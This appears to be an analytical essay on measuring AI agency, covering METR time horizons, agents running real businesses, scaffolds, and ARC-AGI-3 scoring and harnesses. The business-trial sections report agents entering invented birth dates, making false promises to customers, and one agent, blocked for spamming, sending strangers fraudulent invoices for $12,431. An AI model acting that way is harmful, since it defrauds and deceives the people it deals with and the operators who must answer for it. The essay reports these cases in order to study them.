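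The models tested are now old, and the experiment left out models that reason at length before acting because they kept making up the simulator's replies. It also had no human participants, so the results do not show that models are less goal-directed than people. Many of us would measure a block twice and move on. The same formula would work for people if they did the same separate tasks first.

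Persistence is a more familiar measure. Psychologists give people anagrams, some of them unsolvable, and time how long they keep trying. Everitt and colleagues made a tower collapse and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. But a model that is stuck repeating its last output can also look persistent. To tell goal-directed behaviour from habit, psychologists make the outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour stops. A tester could do this by telling the model halfway through the task that nobody needs the tower any more.

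*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined how to separate goals from capability. The researchers first tested an agent's basic skills, then changed its environment without making the task harder. The agent handled these changes well, along with goals that required intermediate steps. It was less reliable when the environment contained something that looked like a goal but was irrelevant to the task. The researchers also trained probes, small programs used to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the model reasoned. A probe can find this information even when the agent fails, which helps distinguish a missing goal from a missing skill. But finding the information does not prove that the model uses it.

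All these tests specify the goal in advance. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed instead checking whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many simple goals, each rewarding only a few outcomes. This could reveal that a system is pursuing a goal before anyone knows what the goal is. They tried the idea only in toy environments.

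### What a time horizon measures

The best-known figure about AI agents comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and gives each task to the agent six times. It then fits a curve that can be written as

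P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people t hours, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P(t) is one half. If h were 27 hours and β were 1, the agent would complete 75% of nine-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour ones.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The claim that AI can do only short tasks is therefore out of date for software work of this kind.

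The 27-hour figure measures task difficulty, and METR explicitly rejects reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A task's difficulty also need not match the independence it requires. Watching a mailbox for a month and forwarding the one invoice that arrives would require an agent to operate independently for a month, but a person would need only about a minute to do the actual work. An agent might also do a 27-hour programming task in one sitting, after someone else had chosen the task, written the instructions and set up the automatic scoring.

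The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration, as METR (2026) pointed out. The professionals in the comparison group know as little about the project as a new freelancer would, so the horizon is a poor guide to how AI compares with employees who know the project well.

The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that treating the human times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The difficulty added by each doubling also varies with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes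 to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's newer tests also include work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is closer to choosing a goal than anything in the main task set, because the designer has to decide which question is worth asking. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

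### Work without a helper

Counting how often people have to step in is a more direct measure of independence. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

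These were real, messy tasks, which probably explains much of the difference from METR's results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own data. His METR figures are estimates converted from another index of capability, so the ratio is uncertain. But METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. OpenAI's figure also has a weakness, because its staff choose which tasks to give the agents. If they choose harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the progress.

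A harder test gives an agent a broad aim and lets it find its own tasks. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models had to think of business ideas and make as much profit as they could from real customers. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each model started five businesses on November 30, and each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and email. The agents could advertise but could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

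| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

All fifteen businesses lost money. Andon Labs ranked the models by profit, so Astra came first without selling anything, and a business that did nothing would have beaten them all. The ranking is a reasonable measure of profit but doesn't measure agency well. Fable came second, although it had found markets for same-day funeral programmes and for energy-code reports that builders need for permits.

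Requests for help are more informative here. The rules allowed no such requests, but Astra filed 21, while Neon completed tasks that the other models tried to pass to a person. Neon also twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not have. Scoring models higher for making fewer requests would therefore favor reckless ones unless the tester also counted the actions that someone later had to correct.

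Nobody gave fifteen people the same $1,000 and 77 hours, and most of them would probably have lost money too. The only human comparison is that 1.7% of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, against about 4% for a typical business run by people, which had presumably been operating for more than three days.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. The simulation supplies a product and customers, which the real businesses had to find for themselves, so Astra 6.2's result in the real trial does not contradict this score. A longer real trial had mixed results. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent in Stockholm that obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. In about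 a month the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, partly because the agent forgot what it had already ordered.

Sticking to a goal is especially hard when people want something else. Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and adjusted the setup at the same time, so comparing the two phases cannot show which change mattered.

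### What the scaffold contributes

A bare model never acts unprompted, because it computes nothing until some software calls it. This is true of every model, however capable, so testing for unprompted action can't distinguish between them. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the scaffold as an automatic prompt engineer, since it supplies the prompts that a person would otherwise have to write. A more useful test measures how much the scaffold has to put in those prompts.

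An agent can need very little prompting to pursue a goal. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent called Saul, which had 24 hours to grow a company that sold a simple health app. 褚 (2026), in *GPT-5.6当老板*, explains that the scaffold kept Saul going by regularly sending the message "continue", which contained no plan. Saul inspected the accounts, found places in the code to improve, decided that finding customers mattered more, and spent most of the day looking for a way to reach them. It made 1,129 tool calls and gained five users but no revenue. Saul would have stopped without the regular messages, but they do not explain why it looked for customers.

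An agent can also decide to do nothing. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, one of them for over 40 hours without a break. Astra's small losses show that inactivity is sometimes the best available plan, so the sleeping is not clear evidence of missing initiative. Other agents in the same trial were very active. When email providers blocked the agent running on Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it switched to sending strangers invoices, totalling $12,431, for work it had not done. Although it behaved badly, it changed its method and kept its aim, as the intentional stance would lead us to expect from something pursuing money.

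The firm could test initiative by sending its assistant an hourly message that contains only the time. Over a month, testers would give the assistant and new employees the same 20 situations that a good employee would deal with unasked, such as an overdue payment or a double-booked meeting. The claim that the assistant lacks initiative would fail if the assistant dealt with at least as many situations as the new employees did, and the firm had to undo no more of its unrequested actions than of theirs. The hourly message is hardly an unfair advantage, since employees also use the time as a cue to start work.

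Subgoals and retries need more care. If the scaffold contains a list such as "find a customer, write an offer, send it, try again after two days", its builders have done the planning. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents did better when someone split a goal into smaller ones with detailed instructions. A tester can delete the list so that the model has to do this planning. If the agent then writes a similar list, the scaffold was only saving time, but if it stops after a customer's first refusal, the persistence came from the scaffold.

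Elaborate scaffolds do not always add much to the basic loop. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong essay, argues that much of the recent improvement in real work came from the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's own scaffold is almost certainly worse. But METR (2026) found that, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither agent produced longer time horizons than METR's default scaffolds. Those defaults include the plain ReAct loop and Triframe, which adds an adviser that considers strategy before each action.

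METR's result seems to conflict with the software repair tests of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, where fuller scaffolds did better than a minimal one. But METR adjusts its own scaffold to avoid needless failures, and commercial features such as asking the user a question are of little help in its tasks. The result also covers only two models, now about a year old, and does not show that schedules or retries would be unimportant in running a shop.

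### Whether a borrowed goal counts

Someone might accept that Saul acted, planned and persisted, but object that the goal of growing the company belonged to Bottleneck Labs, not Saul, because Bottleneck Labs put it in the prompt. This is the third of the four claims, that AI does not choose its own goals, and it is a stronger objection than the complaint that agents need a timer.

But if an outside cause disqualifies a goal, people have no goals of their own either. Evolution gave us hunger, parents and teachers shape our ambitions, and the employee chases the unpaid bill because her manager asked her to. The objector therefore needs to name some difference between her and the assistant other than where their goals came from.

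One candidate difference is which goals remain when the instruction is removed. If we delete Saul's prompt, the goal of growing the company disappears. The employee also loses her interest in the bill when she changes jobs, but she keeps the wish to earn a living that made her care about it. However, a model keeps some tendencies from training, and these can override a prompt. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a form, even though its assigned goal was profit, and called it "a false statement about identity". Agents have also sometimes pursued aims that their operators did not set. Tests can establish which tendencies persist across prompts and how much profit, for instance, an agent will give up for them.

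Another possible difference is that people can evaluate their own goals. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that what matters is whether we want to be moved by a desire. An addict who embraces his craving has made it his own, unlike one who hates it but is still driven by it. A model can easily write that it endorses its goal, but this is no better evidence than its writing that it was too nervous to concentrate. A better test would separately give an agent good and bad reasons to abandon its goal, and check whether it distinguishes them consistently across many sessions. The ARC-AGI-3 games test the related ability to find a goal in the first place.

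The objection is stronger when it concerns how the system acquired its goal. If a scientist secretly rewired someone overnight so that she wanted to collect unpaid bills and wholeheartedly endorsed that goal, many people would still deny that it was really hers. Training resembles this more than it resembles a good education, because an algorithm adjusts the weights and the model has no chance to argue. Upbringing lies in between, since small children do not choose their first values but can later question them. This version of the objection may be a good one, but it is a claim about the system's history, so a score on a business trial is not evidence for or against it. It would apply equally to an agent that outperformed every human manager.

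The remaining claim is that nothing is at stake for the system. Bottleneck Labs warned Saul that it would shut the company down for good unless revenue and user numbers grew significantly. A human owner would have had something to lose, but on the account of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, Saul did not, because GPT-5.6 Sol's weights would be the same whether or not the company closed. The warning may well have changed Saul's behaviour, and running the trial again without it would show by how much. But if an agent worked harder under threat, that would show only that the words in the prompt affected it. Whether the closure would be bad for the agent depends on what kind of thing it is, and the three accounts disagree about that before any test begins.

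## ARC-AGI-3: one model, very different scores

The games of ARC-AGI-3 come without a stated goal, and people have played every one of them, whereas the agents that ran real businesses started with a goal and no people attempted the same trials. The leading score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 100% in November. But in September one model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with one software harness and 99.9% with another, so a score on this benchmark means little unless we know which harness the model used.

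### Intelligence as efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 is based on a definition from François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argues that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, not skill at particular tasks. Skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because it can also come from priors, meaning whatever is built into a system, or from experience, such as practice and training data. A chess program that beats everyone after a hundred million practice games is very skilled, but a child who plays decently after fifty may be better at learning. By this definition, if two systems have the same priors and experience, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled at unfamiliar tasks.

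Chollet could agree with Chen and his co-authors that a chess master who learned slowly is as good as one who learned fast, but he would call the faster learner more intelligent.

ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Nobody can test every skill, so the benchmark tests a narrower difference, that people need fewer actions than AI systems to solve a game new to both. ARC Prize specified in advance that a system would beat the benchmark, and so refute this difference, if it matched human action efficiency on average across all the private games, seeing each for the first time.

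People and models can't have equal priors, so the designers tried to make the difference irrelevant. The games rely only on "core knowledge", such as knowing that objects persist and collide, shapes can rotate, and some things pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and green does not mean "go". Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. To check for similarity within the set, the designers looked for a single program that could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If one existed, the games were probably too similar.

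Experience is harder to control, because a developer can train a model on millions of similar tasks. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colors, although the prompt had not specified which number stood for which color.

### The games and the people who played them

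A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn she can press a key, undo her last action or select a cell, though many games allow only some of these. Nothing moves until she acts. She has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers also have a program make a million random moves in each game, and they reject the game if the program solves any level after the tutorial.

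The player therefore has to find a goal, which is one of the abilities people mean when they say AI lacks agency. But the designers set that goal beforehand, so a system that finds it has worked out what they wanted without choosing an aim of its own.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presents 342 recordings of people playing the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only six of the twelve who tried tr87 did. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people beat each game, not that any one person beat them all.

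### Scoring a level by hand

ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so a model may reason for as long as it likes between moves. The human baseline h for a level is the number of actions taken by the median first-time player who completed it, or by the slower of the two middle players if the number of players is even. If the AI completes the level in a actions, it scores

s = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

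and if it never completes the level, it scores 0.

Suppose four people complete a level in 18, 22, 24 and 31 actions. The baseline is 24. An AI that takes 30 actions scores (24/30)², or 64%, and one that takes 48 scores 25%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trial and error.

Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, the score is

G = (1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + n × sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

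An AI that completes only the first three of six levels, with scores of 1, 0.64 and 0.25, gets (1 + 1.28 + 0.75)/21, or 14%. Perfect play on those three levels would earn only 6/21, or 29%. The final score is the average over all games.

These rules are milder than the original ones. In March, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, and beating it earned no bonus, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

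The LessWrong user momom2 objects that the measure guarantees high human scores, penalizes anything below them and comes close to a pass-or-fail test. The last point seems overstated, since later results have spread across the whole range. But the human standard is stricter than it looks. People who give up on a level don't affect its baseline, and the player who took 31 actions would score only 60% for a level she solved. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is about twice the average tester's.

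The measure also leaves out most of what Chollet's definition calls experience. It counts the actions a model takes in a game, but not the text and games it trained on. A high score shows that a system learns a new game in few actions, given everything it already knows.

### From 0.51% to 100%

Anyone can study the public games and build software around them. The semi-private games are unpublished, though ARC Prize has to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models. The two sets differ in difficulty. With the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

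| Month (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Official | Semi-private | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Public | 38.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.4% |
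| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema | Public | 99.0% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

Not all of the early progress came from better models. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* announced both a record of 1.5% and a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information from one move to the next.

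Claude Opus 5 then quadrupled the July record. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the short testing window left no time to try the model's highest reasoning effort. Some people suspected that Anthropic had trained the model on similar games. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits the suspected training. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning, and both could be right.

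The Schema results come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They ran every game once. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. This raises the average a little, because a rerun can raise a game's score but never lower it.

By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Cheaper models from the same autumn scored far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%.

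### What each harness keeps between moves

Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, yet it scored low in these games and seemed slow and confused, so OpenAI looked into the harness. Bigio and Sanders found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

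OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping old messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses, which it described in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. The preserved state is opaque, so the tester cannot read what the model carries from move to move.

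| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

Astra's score depends heavily on how much it reasons with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. The likely reason is that with the Standard harness, Astra keeps losing track of what it has worked out about the game and has to reconstruct it on every move, so more reasoning helps each time. With the adapter, it would remember the game and have to work it out only once. This would also explain why the better scores cost less.

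TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Astra presumably had little private reasoning to preserve in that case, so much of the adapter's advantage may come from keeping a better record of the game. OpenAI's published scores for Sol can't settle this because both settings changed at once. Running the games with each setting on its own would separate their effects.

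TNW also points out that the most widely quoted comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, uses a different harness for each model, and admits that it published the comparison without saying so. With the plainer harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The gap is then 55 points rather than 92, which is still a large improvement in two months.

### Does the harness withhold memory, or does the adapter add it?

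People who prefer the adapter score can point out that the players who set the human baseline remembered their earlier reasoning, while the Standard harness discards the model's. On move 40, a person still knows what she suspected on move 39 and why she gave up the idea. With the Standard harness, a model is more like a player who forgets the game after each move and then reads a note she wrote to herself. OpenAI adds that its models keep their reasoning both in training and in its products, so discarding it makes them work in an unfamiliar way. On this reading, the Standard score underestimates Astra's competence.

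On the opposite reading, the adapter is software that remembers for the model, because the bare model has no memory between calls. The Standard harness also allows remembering, since the model can write down anything, so a model that takes good notes should lose little. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, although Astra has the higher score in ARC Prize's main table. The two models may differ in how well they choose what to write down, and an adapter would hide any such difference.

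Adapters also differ between companies. Chollet told The Decoder that this creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds it acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost. He distinguishes such general settings from harnesses built for the benchmark.

The adapter score seems to be the better evidence about the difference ARC Prize set out to test, because the adapter lets both the model and the human players remember the game. Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the levels, which refutes the claim that AI systems need more actions than people to learn games of this kind. The Standard score is more useful for ranking models under equal conditions and for judging how well a model works from its own notes. Neither score counts against the claim that a bare model remembers nothing between calls, because both harnesses carry some information from one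 call to the next.

Relay teams of people could provide a human comparison for the Standard harness too. A new person would make each move, seeing only what the harness would show the model, including the previous player's notes. If such teams scored about 60%, Astra's 62.7% would be an ordinary result for a player who has to rely on notes. If they scored 95%, Astra would have a weakness in writing or using notes.

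### Keeping information and imposing a method

Retained reasoning would help with almost any long task. Schema also has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the recorded moves, and use it to plan future moves. Zeng and colleagues compare this to how a physicist works.

Sol's results on the public games show roughly how much each kind of help contributed. Retaining its state raised its score by 25 points, from 13.3% to 38.3%. With Schema it scored 95.4%, which is 57 points higher. The 57-point figure is approximate because it includes the reruns and because Schema keeps a record of the game as well as imposing a method.

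With Schema, the model still has to discover each game's rules. But Schema's builders had already decided that a program could represent such a game and that the model should test its theory before relying on it, and deciding how to investigate is part of what the games test. The method also suits a world in which the same move always has the same effect, and would be much less useful to an agent running a café.

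In April, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reported a score of 95.3% on the public games for its own Human Intelligence Harness, which had as much human intelligence as possible built into it. The best models were then scoring around 1% or less with the official harness. A harness can also help on some games and not others. With one designed around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but stayed at 0% on another game.

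By late 2026, strong models seemed to need much less instruction. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, scored 99.95% with a harness that logs every move and lets the model search the log. In the research behind that design, an external log used about a fifth as many billed tokens as specialized harnesses such as Schema, with similar scores. Alexis Fox and co-authors won ARC Prize's paper award for a similar idea, which is to give a model its complete history and let it search that history with code.

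Astra also did by itself much of what Schema had required. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, welcomed this. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. If he is right, Astra should do noticeably worse in games where the same move sometimes has different effects, a kind of game that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't include.

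### How much of the gap the adapter closes

If we treat the Standard score as unaided and the human baseline as 100%, the share of the gap that the adapter closes for GPT-6 Astra is

(99.9 − 62.7) / (100 − 62.7) = 99.7%

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 95% |
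| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 88% |

The Standard scores of the last three models come from Faisal's report. ARC Prize lists one score per model without naming the harness, but its scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores in that report, so Fable's 97.7% is probably an adapter score too.

These shares depend heavily on which human score we use as the standard. For Sol on the public games, OpenAI's two settings closed 25 of the 86.7 percentage points between the model and the official baseline, or 29% of the gap. If we use the average tester's estimated score of 48%, they closed 25 of 34.7 points, or 72%. If the average tester did about as well on the semi-private games, Astra was ahead even with the Standard harness, so there was no gap for the adapter to close.

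"Unaided" isn't quite accurate either, because the Standard harness already lets a model keep notes. The shares therefore measure how much the adapter adds beyond those notes. To measure how much memory adds to a model that has none, ARC Prize would have to run the games with nothing carried over between moves.

Squaring also distorts the distances. A system that completed every level slightly inefficiently, using 26% more actions than the baseline, would score about 63%, the same as one that played most levels perfectly but could not solve the rest.

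The games also take most people only a few minutes, and the designers wanted people to solve each one within about 20. A 40-year career at 1,700 hours a year is about 200,000 times as long as a 20-minute game. The adapter has to preserve what a model has learned since the game began, and each game is deliberately unlike the last. An office job, by contrast, requires memories that last for months and help with other work. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn within a single task, but almost no evidence that it can learn from one month to the next.

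### Why there will be a fourth version

ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Several leading models score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so it can no longer distinguish them, and ARC Prize acknowledges that Astra has met the benchmark's standard. It also notes that the games have deterministic mechanics and fixed goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. In September it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require creating new ideas and not just applying known ones.

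ARC Prize has an answer to critics who might accuse it of moving the goalposts. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it conceded the result before asking for something harder. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes the series as measuring whatever gap remains between AI and people, so its target moves by definition. The claim that some gap remains would then fail only if designers could no longer find tasks that people do better than machines.

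Testing for invention will make it harder to compare models with people. At least two ordinary people beat each game in ARC-AGI-3, but most people seldom have an idea that is new to the world. If the new tasks require such ideas, most people might fail them too, and the comparison group would have to be inventors. If an idea only has to be new to the player, ordinary people can still be the baseline, but evaluators will have to show that the idea was not in the model's training data.
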